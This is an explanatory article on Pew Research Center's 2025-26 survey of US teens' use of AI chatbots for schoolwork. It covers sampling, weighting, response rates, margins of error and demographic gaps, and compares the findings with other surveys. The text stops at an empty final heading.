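# Pew's 2026 survey of US teens on AI chatbots, schoolwork and cheating

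## How Pew surveyed teens, and how to read its percentages

The Pew Research Center is an American polling and research organisation that calls itself a nonpartisan "fact tank" and takes no positions on policy. It belongs to The Pew Charitable Trusts, its main funder. In the autumn of 2025 it surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, and one parent of each, about technology. Many of the questions concerned AI chatbots, which are programs that answer typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. Pew gave respondents ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai as examples. A student can ask a chatbot to explain a chemistry problem or, just as easily, to write the lab report, so teachers have had to work out which uses count as cheating.

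Pew published the survey's AI results in two reports. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 9 December 2025) covers how many teens use chatbots (64%), how often, and which ones. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 24 February 2026) covers what teens use chatbots for and what they think of AI. It reports that 54% of teens had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork, and that 59% thought students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. Both reports rest on the same interviews, so any flaw in the sample would affect both, and the February figures do not independently confirm the December ones.

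### From 3,516 invitations to 1,458 pairs

Pew hired the polling company Ipsos, which runs KnowledgePanel, a standing group of people who have agreed to take surveys online. Ipsos recruits members by drawing home addresses at random from the US Postal Service's delivery list and inviting the people who live there (before 2009 it dialled random telephone numbers instead). By one estimate the list covers as much as 98% of the population, though some studies put the coverage in the low 90s. Ipsos gives members without internet access a connection and, if necessary, a device.

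This makes the panel a probability sample, meaning it was drawn at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. If people volunteered instead, a survey about AI might attract mostly those with strong feelings about it. Random selection also lets the pollster know roughly what chance each household had of being chosen, and the corrections and error estimates described below are based on those chances.

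The panel's members are adults, so Ipsos reached teens through their parents. It invited 3,516 members who had said in an earlier survey that they had a child aged 13 to 17. Of these, 2,331 responded and 2,067 confirmed that they still had a child in that age range. Each eligible parent answered some questions and then decided whether Ipsos could contact the teen. If a household had several eligible teens, Ipsos chose one at random.

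At this stage, 449 parents did not give permission, 112 teens never started their part, and 45 teens stopped before the end. Pew then removed three pairs for skipping a third or more of the questions, which left 1,458 pairs.

Parents account for most of that loss. More than a fifth of eligible parents did not let their teen take part, while about nine in ten teens who had permission finished the survey. If cautious parents tend to have teens who use chatbots differently, the survey has missed some of those teens.

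### Oversampling and weighting

Pew invited more Black and Hispanic parents than a proportional draw would have produced, so that it would have enough Black and Hispanic teens to report on each group separately. It also offered non-Hispanic Black panel members $40 for taking part, against $10 for everyone else, and sent an extra reminder to Hispanic members who had not replied. The final sample contained 279 Black, 492 Hispanic and 536 White teens. It had too few Asian teens to report on separately, but their answers count towards the totals.

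A plain average over this sample would give Black and Hispanic teens too much influence on the national figure. Pew corrects for that by weighting, which means counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches the population. It first calculates the parent's weight from the household's chances of joining the panel and of being selected for this survey, including the oversamples. Pew then adjusts the weights to match government figures on age and gender, race and ethnicity, region, income, household size, language proficiency and a few other traits. It repeats the adjustments until all the traits match at once, because correcting the income mix, for example, slightly disturbs the age mix.

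Pew bases each teen's weight on the parent's. A teen with one sibling in the age range had half the chance of being selected within the household, so Pew gives that teen more weight. Finally, it adjusts the weights so that the sample matches US teens who live with their parents. The survey excludes teens who live elsewhere.

Weighting changes the main figures only slightly. Of the 1,458 teens surveyed, 766 (52.5%) had used a chatbot for schoolwork, and weighting raises that share to 54%. It raises the share who had used a chatbot for any purpose from 61% to 64%.

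It is a little surprising that weighting raised the totals, because Black and Hispanic teens use chatbots more than White teens do, and giving them less weight should have lowered the totals. Income probably explains the increase. Faverio and Sidoti found that 66% of teens in households earning $75,000 or more use chatbots, compared with 56% in households earning under $30,000. Teens in the higher-income group make up half the sample by head count and apparently well over half after weighting.

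### What a response rate of 1.2% means

Pew reports two response rates, 45% and 1.2%. The 45% rate covers this survey alone. Of the 3,252 eligible households invited, 1,458 pairs completed the survey; another 264 invited households turned out to be ineligible and are not counted. The 1.2% rate starts from all the households Ipsos first approached to join the panel. About 8% of those approached agreed to join, 33% of those who joined were still active when the survey began, and 45% of those completed it. Multiplying the three percentages gives 1.2%.

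So for every thousand households at the start of the process, about twelve reached the end. That sounds damning, but whether it distorts a result depends on who the twelve are. *Against All Odds*, a paper on how well probability samples withstand falling response rates, cites the formal condition: nonresponse causes no bias if people's likelihood of responding is unrelated to the thing the survey measures. Written out, the bias in a percentage is roughly

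covariance between response probability and answer ÷ average response probability.

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 households, exactly half the teens use chatbots. If users' and non-users' households both respond at 1.2%, the survey's estimate is 50%, which is correct. If users' households respond at 1.4% and the others at 1.0%, the average is still 1.2%, but the sample contains 700 users and 500 non-users, and the estimate rises to 58%. With response rates of 80.2% and 79.8%, the same 0.4-point gap would move the estimate by only about a tenth of a point. When response rates are low, a small difference in who responds can cause a large error, but a low rate doesn't show that such a difference exists.

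Studies disagree on whether surveys with more nonresponse are more biased. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite a 2008 compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its bias. But a 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers, which *Against All Odds* also cites, found more bias where response rates were lower.

Pew Research Center (2012) tested its own telephone polls and found that, after weighting, they remained accurate on most political, social and economic measures, but that participants were more active in civic life than people who did not take part. Keeter, Hatley and colleagues, in *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys*, later judged the bias from low participation to be "limited in scope".

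Those were telephone surveys, whereas this one was online and recruited teens through their parents, so the reassurance applies only in part. The finding about civic life shows that a sample can be accurate on most questions and inaccurate on a particular one. Parents who answer surveys may also supervise homework more closely, and Pew does not weight for that. It is hard to guess which way this would skew the results, because closer supervision might mean that teens use chatbots less, or that their parents show them how to use one.

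### Margins of error

Random samples differ from one another by chance, and the margin of error measures how much. For the full sample of teens, Pew reports a margin of plus or minus 3.3 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level. If Pew repeated the survey many times, and random sampling were the only source of error, a range of 3.3 points either side of each result would contain the true figure about 95 times in 100. For the 54% of teens who had used chatbots for schoolwork, that range is about 51% to 57%.

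For a simple random sample, where every teen has the same chance of selection and counts equally, the textbook formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of people. The margin is widest when p is one half. With 1,458 people it comes to 2.6 points. Pew's 3.3 is larger because weighting has a cost: when some teens count for more than others, the accidents of who they happen to be count for more too. Running the formula backwards from 3.3 points gives an n of roughly 880. For precision, then, Pew's 1,458 weighted teens are worth about as much as 880 teens in a simple random sample.

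Pew sometimes publishes this "effective sample size". *Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (Faverio, Park and Gottfried, 2026), a report from the same survey, lists an effective sample size of 92 for its 172 Black Snapchat users. It puts their margin of error at 10.2 points, exactly what the formula gives for 92 people.

The same calculation works for the groups McClain and colleagues report on. The last column below is calculated from Pew's margins and rounded to the nearest ten.

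| Group | Teens in sample | Pew's margin (points) | Equivalent simple random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teens | 1,458 | 3.3 | 880 |
| Boys | 764 | 4.5 | 470 |
| Girls | 673 | 4.8 | 420 |
| White | 536 | 4.9 | 400 |
| Black | 279 | 7.8 | 160 |
| Hispanic | 492 | 6.1 | 260 |
| Household income under $30,000 | 300 | 7.9 | 150 |
| $30,000 to $74,999 | 431 | 5.9 | 280 |
| $75,000 or more | 727 | 4.2 | 540 |

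The margin of error for a gap between two groups is larger than the margin for either group, because chance affects both estimates. It is roughly the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. In the highest income band, 66% of teens use chatbots, compared with 56% in the lowest. That 10-point gap has a margin of about 9 points, so it probably isn't due to chance in sampling. The middle band, at 60%, is 6 points below the highest, but the margin for that gap is about 7 points. Faverio and Sidoti therefore treat the middle band as no different from either of the others.

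The February tables list no margin of error for the 766 teens who had used chatbots for schoolwork. Pew gives a margin of 4.5 percentage points for the 772 Snapchat users, a group of almost the same size, so the margin for the schoolwork group should be similar.

### Bases, and the questions Pew held back

Pew often asked a question only of teens whose earlier answers made it relevant, so the easiest way to misquote this survey is probably to mistake a percentage's base, the group it describes. Pew first asked all 1,458 teens whether they had heard of chatbots. It asked the 1,380 who had whether they ever used one, and 894 said they did. It then asked only those 894 what they had used chatbots for, and 85% said they had got help with schoolwork. Chatbot users are 64% of all teens, so the share of all teens who had got this help is 85% of 64%, or 54%. Reporting that 85% of all teens use chatbots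 for schoolwork would be badly wrong.

Readers can check which teens any percentage is based on in Pew's topline, a document that gives each question's exact wording, who was asked it and the share who gave each answer. Many questions have two tables, one for the teens who were asked the question and one recalculated for all teens. Pew's charts mostly show percentages of all teens.

The February topline also omits some questions, with the note "additional questions held" at several points. In a questionnaire on another subject, Pew Research Center (2026) used the longer phrase "held for future release", and some held questions from the teen survey did come out later. In January, Pew Research Center (2026) published the questions on banning cellphones in class, and in April Faverio and colleagues published those on social media. But Pew had already released some of the questions missing from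 the February topline. It published how often teens use chatbots, and which ones they use, in December.

Because Pew held back some questions, a question's absence from the topline does not prove that Pew never asked it. One of them comes directly before the question on how often students cheat with chatbots. It may just be the question on what kind of school the teen attends, which Pew needed to leave out homeschooled teens.

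### What kind of answer each figure is

The 54% is based on what teens said about their own behaviour, while the 59% is based on what they said about other people's. The 59% is the share of teens who hold a certain view of their school, and it can't be converted into the share of students who cheat.

Self-reports have their own weaknesses. These teens took part through a parent's panel membership and with that parent's permission, and many presumably answered at home. A web form is more private than an interview, but a teen could still worry about a parent reading the screen. In the same survey, 23% of parents said they would not be OK with their teen getting schoolwork help from a chatbot, so teens in those homes have some reason to deny getting such help.

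Parents' answers are a weak check on teens' answers. Only 51% of parents said their teen used chatbots, compared with 64% of teens who said they did, and 28% of parents were not sure. McClain and colleagues describe this as a gap between parents' perceptions and "what teens are actually doing", which is slightly too strong because the 64% is also self-reported. Still, teens are more likely than their parents to know whether they use chatbots, and it is hard to see why many would falsely claim to.

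Pew asked whether teens had ever used a chatbot for help with schoolwork, so the 54% includes both a girl who tried ChatGPT once in eighth grade and a boy who uses it every evening. The figure doesn't show how heavily teens use chatbots for schoolwork, which Pew asked about in a separate question.

The teens also answered early in the American school year, between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Their answers were more than four months old when Pew published the February report and are now over a year old. For any fixed group of teens, the share who have "ever" done something can rise over time but not fall.

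## What teens said about their own use of chatbots for schoolwork

Pew asked the 894 teens who use chatbots whether they had ever used one for each of eight purposes. Schoolwork was the second most common, just behind searching for information. The table below gives the results from McClain and colleagues for all teens and for chatbot users.

| Have ever used a chatbot to or for | All teens (%) | Chatbot users (%) |
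|---|---|---|
| Search for information | 57 | 89 |
| Get help with schoolwork | 54 | 85 |
| Fun or entertainment | 47 | 74 |
| Summarise an article, book or video | 42 | 65 |
| Create or edit images or videos | 38 | 59 |
| Get news | 19 | 30 |
| Casual conversation | 16 | 25 |
| Get emotional support or advice | 12 | 18 |

Teens answered yes or no to each item, so the same teen can count in all eight rows. The rows also overlap in meaning. For example, a teen studying for a history quiz who asks ChatGPT what started the First World War has searched for information and arguably got help with schoolwork. Pew left teens to decide how to classify such uses, so the three-point gap between the top two rows doesn't mean much.

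The figures may also miss some teens who tried a chatbot and stopped. Pew first asked "Do you ever use" a chatbot, in the present tense, and showed the list only to those who said yes. A teen who tried ChatGPT on one essay and never used it again could reasonably have said no, and would then count as never having used a chatbot for schoolwork.

The 42% figure for summarising covers more than schoolwork, because Pew asked about it in this general list and not among the school tasks described below. It includes teens who wanted the gist of a long video as well as teens who skipped an assigned novel, and Pew has not published a split between them. Angelo (2026), in the Fortune article *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork*, suggests that some teens may never pick up *To Kill a Mockingbird*, given that four in ten use chatbots for summaries. That is probably true of some teens,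 but it is a guess about what they were summarising.

### Research, math and editing

Pew asked the 766 teens who had used chatbots for schoolwork about three tasks. Of these teens, 89% had used a chatbot to help research a topic, 79% to help solve a math problem and 64% to help edit something they had written. These groups make up 48%, 43% and 35% of all teens.

Many of them had done more than one of the three tasks. The shares add up to 232%, so the average schoolwork user had done 2.3 of them. Among schoolwork users, 11% had not used a chatbot for research, 21% had not used one for math and 36% had not used one for editing. Even if no teen was in more than one of those groups, they would total only 68%, so at least 32% of schoolwork users, or about one in six of all US teens, had done all three.

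Pew published no question about whether teens had got a chatbot to write an assignment for them. The closest item was "editing something you wrote", which implies that the student wrote a draft first. The math item is vaguer, because help with solving a problem could mean an explanation of how to factor a quadratic or a list of answers to copy down after photographing the worksheet.

Pew withheld the question immediately after this list, which may or may not be about writing. Until Pew publishes it, the survey can't be used to estimate how many teens hand in work that a chatbot wrote. A photo caption in Angelo's article describes more than half of teens as using AI "to complete their school assignments", which is a stronger claim than anything Pew reported. Pew's 54% is the share of teens who had got help with schoolwork, which would include a teen who once asked a chatbot to define osmosis.

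### How much of their schoolwork

Teens who had got help even once counted as schoolwork users, so Pew also asked them how much of their schoolwork they do with a chatbot's help. Among all teens, 10% said all or most of it, 21% said some and 23% said a little, while 45% don't use chatbots for schoolwork. The 10% figure from McClain and colleagues combines the about 3% of teens who chose "all or almost all" with the 7% who chose "most".

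The same answers give higher percentages when they are calculated from a smaller group of teens. The outer columns of the table below show Pew's figures. The middle column is an estimate for all chatbot users, which multiplies the schoolwork users' figures by 85%, the share of chatbot users who have had help with schoolwork.

| | All teens (%) | Chatbot users (%, estimated) | Schoolwork users (%) |
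|---|---|---|---|
| Used a chatbot to help research a topic | 48 | 76 | 89 |
| Used one to help solve a math problem | 43 | 67 | 79 |
| Used one to help edit their own writing | 35 | 54 | 64 |
| Do all or most schoolwork with a chatbot's help | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| Found chatbots extremely or very helpful for it | 26 | 40 | 47 |

All three columns are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. A teacher who wants to know how many students in a typical class of 30 use a chatbot for most of their schoolwork can use the first column and expect about three. The last column covers only students who use chatbots for schoolwork, and nearly one in five of them use chatbots for most of it.

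The California School Boards Association's blog post *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help* gives 48%, 43% and 35% as shares of teens who use chatbots, but they are shares of all teens. The post therefore understates how common each task is among chatbot users by about 20 to 30 percentage points.

The order of the answer options may have raised the 10% slightly. For several of its scales, including the one on helpfulness, Pew reversed the order of the options for some teens. The topline includes no such instruction for this question, so every teen apparently saw "all or almost all" first. People reading a list on a screen tend to favour options near the top. The effect is usually small, but the group it would inflate is also small, at about 38 teens (5% of 766 schoolwork users).

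A bigger limitation is that the phrase "with the help of" leaves open who did the thinking. A student who writes every assignment herself and then asks a chatbot to check her spelling does all her schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Her friend, who writes four assignments a week alone and has a chatbot write the fifth, can truthfully answer "a little". Pew's scale measures how many of a student's assignments involve a chatbot, but not how much of each assignment the chatbot does, which is presumably what most adults worried about the 10% want to know.

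Many students use AI both to get answers and for other help. In a survey reported in Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), 63% of teens who used AI for schoolwork said they got answers from it, and 77% said they used it without getting direct answers, for instance to brainstorm. At least 40% must therefore have reported doing both.

### How helpful teens found chatbots

Most teens who had used chatbots for schoolwork found them helpful. Among these teens, 14% called them extremely helpful, 33% very helpful and 46% somewhat helpful, while 6% said they were not too helpful and almost none said they were not at all helpful. Because "somewhat helpful" was the most common answer, the results suggest that teens were more satisfied than enthusiastic.

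Pew asked teens how helpful chatbots had been "for completing your schoolwork". A teen who copied out a finished answer could truthfully call that extremely helpful, so the ratings don't measure whether anyone learned anything, which would take experiments to find out. The number of dissatisfied users is also small partly because Pew didn't ask every teen for a rating. Teens who found chatbots useless and stopped using them altogether may have answered no to "Do you ever use" and so never been asked how helpful they were.

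### Differences by race and ethnicity

Black and Hispanic teens were more likely than White teens to use chatbots for schoolwork, and much more likely to say they used them for most of it. The first row below comes from Faverio and Sidoti, and the others come from McClain and colleagues. The figures are percentages of all teens in each group.

| | Black (%) | Hispanic (%) | White (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
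| Use chatbots at all | 69 | 68 | 58 |
| Have used one for help with schoolwork | 60 | 62 | 49 |
| Do all or most schoolwork with a chatbot's help | 18 | 16 | 6 |
| Found chatbots extremely or very helpful for schoolwork | 38 | 32 | 22 |

In the last three rows, the gaps between White teens and each of the other groups are larger than the margin of error, which is about 9 points for Black and White teens and 8 for Hispanic and White teens. The gaps between Black and Hispanic teens are within the margin of error. Word In Black's *Black Teens Lead in AI Use for Schoolwork, Pew Survey Shows* (2026) therefore has a slightly misleading title, because the figure for Hispanic teens was two points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

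Dividing one row of the table by another shows that, among teens who use chatbots, roughly 87% of Black teens, 91% of Hispanic teens and 84% of White teens have used one for schoolwork. These shares are close, so the gap between the groups in getting any help with schoolwork is mostly a gap in whether they use chatbots at all.

Heavy use differs by race and ethnicity even among teens who have all used chatbots for schoolwork. About 30% of Black teens and 26% of Hispanic teens in this group do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with about 12% of White teens. (These shares come from rounded figures and could be off by a point or two.) Any explanation therefore has to account for why some teens use chatbots so much more than others, not just for who uses them.

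Some coverage merged the two gaps. Armentrout's *Black Teens Use AI Chatbots Three Times as Often as White Teens* correctly reports the 18% and the 6%, but then says that Black youth use AI for schoolwork three times as often as White youth. The threefold difference applies only to the small group of teens who reported the most help. Among Black teens, 60% reported getting any help with schoolwork, compared with 49% of White teens, a ratio of about 1.2. The threefold figure is also uncertain. Allowing for sampling error in both percentages, the true ratio could be anything from just under two to about five.

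### Differences by household income

McClain and colleagues report that 20% of teens in households earning under $30,000 a year do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. The figure is 15% for households earning $30,000 to $74,999 and 7% for those earning $75,000 or more.

Only part of the apparent step-by-step pattern across the three bands remains after accounting for the published margins of error, which are 7.9, 5.9 and 4.2 points. The margin for the gap between the lowest and highest bands is √(7.9² + 4.2²), or 8.9 points.

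Pew's published margins of error are also too wide for small percentages, because they assume a 50% share, where the margin is widest. The last column below corrects for this by multiplying each group's margin by 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of that group giving the answer, before combining the two margins.

| Income groups compared | Gap (points) | Margin from Pew's published figures | Margin adjusted for small percentages |
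|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 and $75,000 or more | 13 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| $30,000 to $74,999 and $75,000 or more | 8 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| Under $30,000 and $30,000 to $74,999 | 5 | 9.9 | 7.6 |

By either method, the top income band differs from each of the other two. Teens in households earning under $75,000 are more likely than teens in richer households to do most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. The 5-point difference between the two lower bands could be chance, so these results do not show that the poorest teens do this more than those in the middle. McClain and colleagues also treat the lower bands as similar.

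Overall chatbot use follows the opposite pattern. Faverio and Sidoti found that 56% of teens in the lowest income band use chatbots, compared with 66% in the highest. Together, the two results imply that roughly 36% of chatbot users in the lowest band do all or most of their schoolwork with one, compared with about 11% in the highest. Pew has not published the share of teens in each band who have had any chatbot help with schoolwork, so it's unclear whether that share rises or falls with income.

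### Boys and girls

Boys and girls show no comparable gap. Faverio and Sidoti found that 63% of boys and 64% of girls use chatbots, and Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* reports that boys and girls generally use them for the same kinds of tasks. The margin of error for the difference between boys and girls is between 6 and 7 points, so the survey could have missed a modest difference.

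Boys were more likely than girls to expect AI to have a positive effect on their own lives over the next 20 years (41% to 30%). Girls are evidently willing to use chatbots despite doubts about AI, so equal usage does not mean that the two groups feel the same way about it.

### What could explain the gaps

Pew measured these differences at one point in time and did not publish an analysis of their causes. The race and income tables are also not independent findings. Black and Hispanic families in the United States have lower incomes on average than White families, so a difference caused entirely by income would also appear in the race table, and vice versa. Separating the two would require comparing Black, Hispanic and White teens within the same income band. Pew has the data to do this, since it weights by race and income jointly, but it has not published such a table. The results would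 be rough, because splitting the 279 Black teens into three equal groups would raise the margin of error from 7.8 points to about 13.5 for each group.

The published figures make it hard to believe that income explains all of the racial differences in heavy use. If it did, teens with the same income would be equally likely to be heavy users whatever their race, and each racial group's figure would be a weighted average of the figures for the three income bands (20%, 15% and 7%). But the figure for White teens is 6%, lower than it would be if they all lived in the top income band. For Black teens to reach 18%, at least 60% of them would have to live in households earning under $30,000, well above any realistic share.

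Race alone doesn't explain the differences either, because the 20% in the lowest income band is higher than the figure for any racial or ethnic group that Pew reports. Sampling error makes both arguments less certain, but to overturn them it would have to have shifted several figures in the right directions at once. Most likely both race and income matter, or something related to both does.

Coverage of the report has offered several possible explanations. José Luis Vilson, who runs EduColor, a nonprofit that supports students of colour, told Word In Black that Black students may get less attention at school and have less access to tutoring and mentoring, and so turn to a chatbot. This fits the heavy-use figures quite well, since heavy use is more common in households earning less than $75,000, and families that can't pay for a tutor have more use for a free substitute.

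Vilson's explanation, unequal access to tutoring, fits less well with the racial gap in whether teens use chatbots for schoolwork at all. Earlier Pew figures collected in Britebound's *Teens and the AI Future* (2026) show almost no gap in the autumn of 2023, when 13% of Black teens and 11% of both White and Hispanic teens had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. A year later the figures were 31% for both Black and Hispanic teens and 22% for White teens. Unequal access to tutoring is an old problem and can't have changed that much in twelve months. A shortage of tutors may only start to matter once most students have heard of chatbots, but Vilson's explanation would need to include something like that, and Pew published no question about tutoring that could test it.

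TheGrio, a news site for Black readers, makes a related argument about overcrowded and underfunded schools. Its evidence is thin, coming partly from an essay about schools in Sacramento and partly from an older Walton Family Foundation survey. In that survey, 77% of Hispanic students, 72% of Black students and 70% of White students used AI, and the two-point gap between Black and White students barely needs explaining.

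A lack of teacher training is another suggested reason for Black students' higher use of AI. Word In Black's *Black Students Are Leading in AI Use. Their Teachers Aren't Getting Trained* (2026) cites federal data showing that nearly 60% of schools serving mostly students of colour have at least some staff trained in AI, compared with 75% of mostly White schools. Allen Antoine, a computer science education director quoted in the article, argues that without guidance students may let chatbots do whole assignments. That could be true of how students use chatbots, but it is less convincing as a reason for using them more. An untrained teacher might just as well discourage students from using AI, and Britebound found lower use where teachers discouraged it.

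In a Common Sense Media survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, children who struggle with schoolwork said they use AI more often (Education Week, 2026). This seems a more promising explanation for the income gap. If schools serve poorer students worse, more of those students will struggle, which would account for some of the gap. But students could also be falling behind because a chatbot has been doing their practice for them.

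A less discussed possibility is that heavy chatbot use is part of heavier internet use in general. Faverio and Sidoti found that 55% of Black teens and 52% of Hispanic teens are online almost constantly, compared with 27% of White teens. By income, the figures are 54% in the lowest band, 49% in the middle and 35% in the highest. The pattern for doing most schoolwork with a chatbot is similar, so heavier internet use could account for the differences by both race and income, which is harder to do with school-based explanations. A teen who always has a phone in hand may reach for it during homework too. But this doesn't explain why some groups are online more.

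Another possible explanation is that some groups of teens choose strong answers more readily than others. "Almost constantly", "all or almost all" and "extremely helpful" are all at the top of their scales, so this tendency would produce the same gap on every question. Black teens were also the most likely to say they were extremely or very confident using chatbots, at 37%, compared with 26% of Hispanic teens and 23% of White teens. They may well be more confident, but self-reports cannot distinguish that from a difference in how teens use the scale.

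The racial gap Pew found may not be stable, so it may be too early to settle on a cause. Pew found that 35% of Black teens, 33% of Hispanic teens and 22% of White teens used chatbots daily. Britebound surveyed 3,000 students aged 13 to 18 just after Pew, in October and November 2025, and found the opposite order, with 75% of Asian teens, 69% of White teens, 65% of Hispanic teens and 61% of Black teens using AI at least a few times a week.

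Britebound suggests that its broader wording ("AI tools" instead of chatbots), the timing or the make-up of the samples may account for the conflict. The surveys were only weeks apart, so timing can't explain much. The samples are a more likely explanation. Britebound used demographic quotas in an online survey, which ensures the right number of Black teens but not that they are typical of Black teens, so Pew's random sample deserves more weight. Britebound also found more use among boys than girls and calls this consistent across surveys, but Pew's survey doesn't show that gap.

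The two surveys' results differ less on family background. In Britebound's survey, teens whose parents lack a four-year degree were about twice as likely as others to use AI rarely or never, which is consistent with Pew's finding that fewer low-income teens use chatbots at all. Britebound asked how often teens use AI for any purpose, so its results can't confirm or contradict Pew's finding that low-income teens are more likely to use chatbots for most of their schoolwork.

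### What parents knew

In the survey, 64% of teens said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teen did. Another 28% of parents were not sure, 18% said their teen did not use chatbots, and 4% had not heard of them.

Angelo writes that some teens are "shielding" their use from their parents, "or at least using the technology without their knowledge". The second claim is better supported than the first, because the totals could add up without any teen hiding their use or any parent giving a wrong answer. In that case, 51% of teens would be users whose parents know they use chatbots, and 18% would be non-users whose parents know they don't. The remaining 13% who use chatbots and 18% who don't would all have parents who were unsure or had never heard of chatbots.

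Some parents were probably mistaken, in both directions, and the totals can't show how many. Depending on which parents and teens gave which answers, the share of chatbot-using teens whose parents know about it could be as low as 23% or as high as 80%. Pew interviewed parents and teens in pairs, so it could calculate the actual share by matching their answers, but it has not published that figure.

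An earlier survey by Common Sense Media did make that comparison and found that only 37% of parents whose teens used AI were aware of it, according to NewsNation's *Most teens use AI with little oversight*. Chatbots were newer to families then, and the survey covered AI platforms generally, so the figure is a poor guide to what parents knew in late 2025. But it shows that the share of teen users' parents who know about the use can be much lower than the 80% that a quick comparison of Pew's totals might suggest.

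At every income level, fewer parents said their teen used chatbots than teens said they did. The figures were 42% of parents and 56% of teens in the lowest income band, 42% and 60% in the middle, and 54% and 66% in the highest. Parents in the highest band were also more likely than those in the lowest to have talked with their teen about chatbots (56% versus 43%). So the households where teens most often rely on a chatbot for schoolwork are not the ones where parents most often discuss it, although Pew's tables don't show whether the heavy users themselves had those conversations.

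Monica Anderson, who co-wrote the Pew report, told Angelo that the mismatch comes partly from how new the technology is to families, and that parents are more aware of their children's use of apps like Instagram and TikTok. That seems plausible, since a parent can see a teen's Instagram account more easily than a chatbot open in a browser tab during homework. Pew also asked parents only whether their teen uses chatbots at all, so the 51% who said yes could include a father who knows his daughter has ChatGPT on her phone but not that she uses it for chemistry.

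## How the figures compare with earlier and later surveys

Before 2025, Pew had twice asked teens about using ChatGPT for schoolwork. In the autumn of 2023, 13% of US teens said they had done so, and a year later 26% did. Pew changed the question in 2025, so the 54% from that year isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures, and McClain and colleagues rightly don't compare it with the 26%. Small (2026), in *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'*, does, calling the 54% "double the rate from just one year ago". The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) also gives the 26%, but makes clear that it was for ChatGPT alone.

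### Pew's three surveys

The surveys match in most other respects. Each time, Pew recruited about 1,400 teens aged 13 to 17 through parents on KnowledgePanel and surveyed them in September and October, at the same point in the school year. The table combines the 2025 results with those in Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork* and *About 1 in 5 U.S. teens who've heard of ChatGPT*. The 57% is an estimate, calculated by dividing 54% by 95%.

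| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teens surveyed | 1,453 | 1,391 | 1,458 |
| Product in the question | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | Any AI chatbot |
| Had heard of it (%) | 67 | 79 | 95 |
| Had used it for schoolwork, of those who had heard of it (%) | 19 | 34 | 57 |
| Had used it for schoolwork, of all teens (%) | 13 | 26 | 54 |

In both 2023 and 2024, Pew asked every teen who had heard of ChatGPT, "Have you ever used ChatGPT to help with your schoolwork?", according to the topline from Pew Research Center (2025). The rise from 13% to 26% is therefore a real doubling on the same question. A little of it came from more teens having heard of ChatGPT, but if awareness had stayed at 67%, the 2024 figure would still have been about 23% (34% of 67%). Among teens who had heard a lot about ChatGPT, the share who had used it for schoolwork rose from 36% in 2023 to 56% in 2024.

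In 2025, Pew asked, "Have you ever used artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" and listed "Get help with schoolwork" among eight purposes. A teen who used only Google's Gemini for homework would have answered no to the 2024 question and yes to this one, which raises the 2025 figure.

Another change lowers the 2025 figure. The 2025 question probably missed teens who had tried a chatbot and stopped, whereas in 2024 they could still answer yes. Nobody knows how many such teens there are, so it's unclear how far the two effects offset each other.

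### How much the wider wording could matter

The 2025 survey limits how large the first effect can be. Faverio and Sidoti found that 64% of teens use some chatbot and 59% use ChatGPT, so only 5% use chatbots but not ChatGPT. Even if all of that 5% had used a chatbot for schoolwork, at least 49% of all teens would be ChatGPT users who had gotten help with schoolwork from some chatbot.

Pew asked which chatbots teens use and what they use chatbots for, but it published no question connecting the two, so the survey doesn't show that 49% had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. A teen might write stories with ChatGPT and do math homework with Gemini, which 23% of teens use.

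The difference in wording is still very unlikely to explain the whole increase. If the share of teens using ChatGPT for schoolwork had stayed at 26%, the other 28% who reported schoolwork help would all have got it from other chatbots. At most 5% of teens could be in that group because they don't use ChatGPT, so at least 23% would have to be ChatGPT users who never used it for schoolwork. They would be nearly half of the 49% who use ChatGPT and got schoolwork help from a chatbot, which is not believable when ChatGPT is more than twice as popular as its nearest rival.

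A more realistic guess is that 92% of teens who use chatbots for schoolwork use ChatGPT, the same share as among chatbot users generally, and that all of them use it for schoolwork. The 2025 figure for ChatGPT would then be about 50%, still nearly double the 26%.

The comparison could also be wrong because Pew didn't ask about chatbots other than ChatGPT in 2024. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that studies children's media use, cites its own 2024 report, in which seven in ten teens aged 13 to 18 had used at least one type of generative AI tool. Some of them were presumably getting homework help from tools other than ChatGPT. If so, the share using any chatbot for schoolwork in 2024 was higher than 26%, and it less than doubled by 2025. Use clearly rose a great deal between the two surveys, but saying it doubled is a guess because the published data don't show how much higher the 2024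 share was.

### National surveys since Pew's

Common Sense Media's 2026 figures are much higher than Pew's. Its first census of AI use surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 between 18 and 26 March 2026. It found that 86% use or interact with AI, and that 85% of those children use it for help with schoolwork or homework. The polling company SSRS invited the children through parents on its own panel and surveyed them online (SSRS, *The Common Sense Media Census*, 2026), much as Ipsos did for Pew.

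This 85% is easy to confuse with Pew's 85%, which was a share of teen chatbot users. The census figure to compare with Pew's 54% is the share of all children surveyed, about 73% (85% of 86%).

Common Sense Media carried out a second survey, of teens only, with the research organisation NORC in April and May 2026. *Is AI Helping Kids Think or Thinking for Them?* (Murphy, 2026) reports that seven in ten of the teens surveyed use AI for schoolwork.

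The research organisation RAND surveyed students in December 2025, between Pew's fieldwork and the census. The survey included college students, so its results wouldn't be directly comparable with Pew's even if the questions were the same. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026) reports that use increased and that male and female students were equally likely to use AI, as Pew found for boys and girls.

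### NPR's "four out of five"

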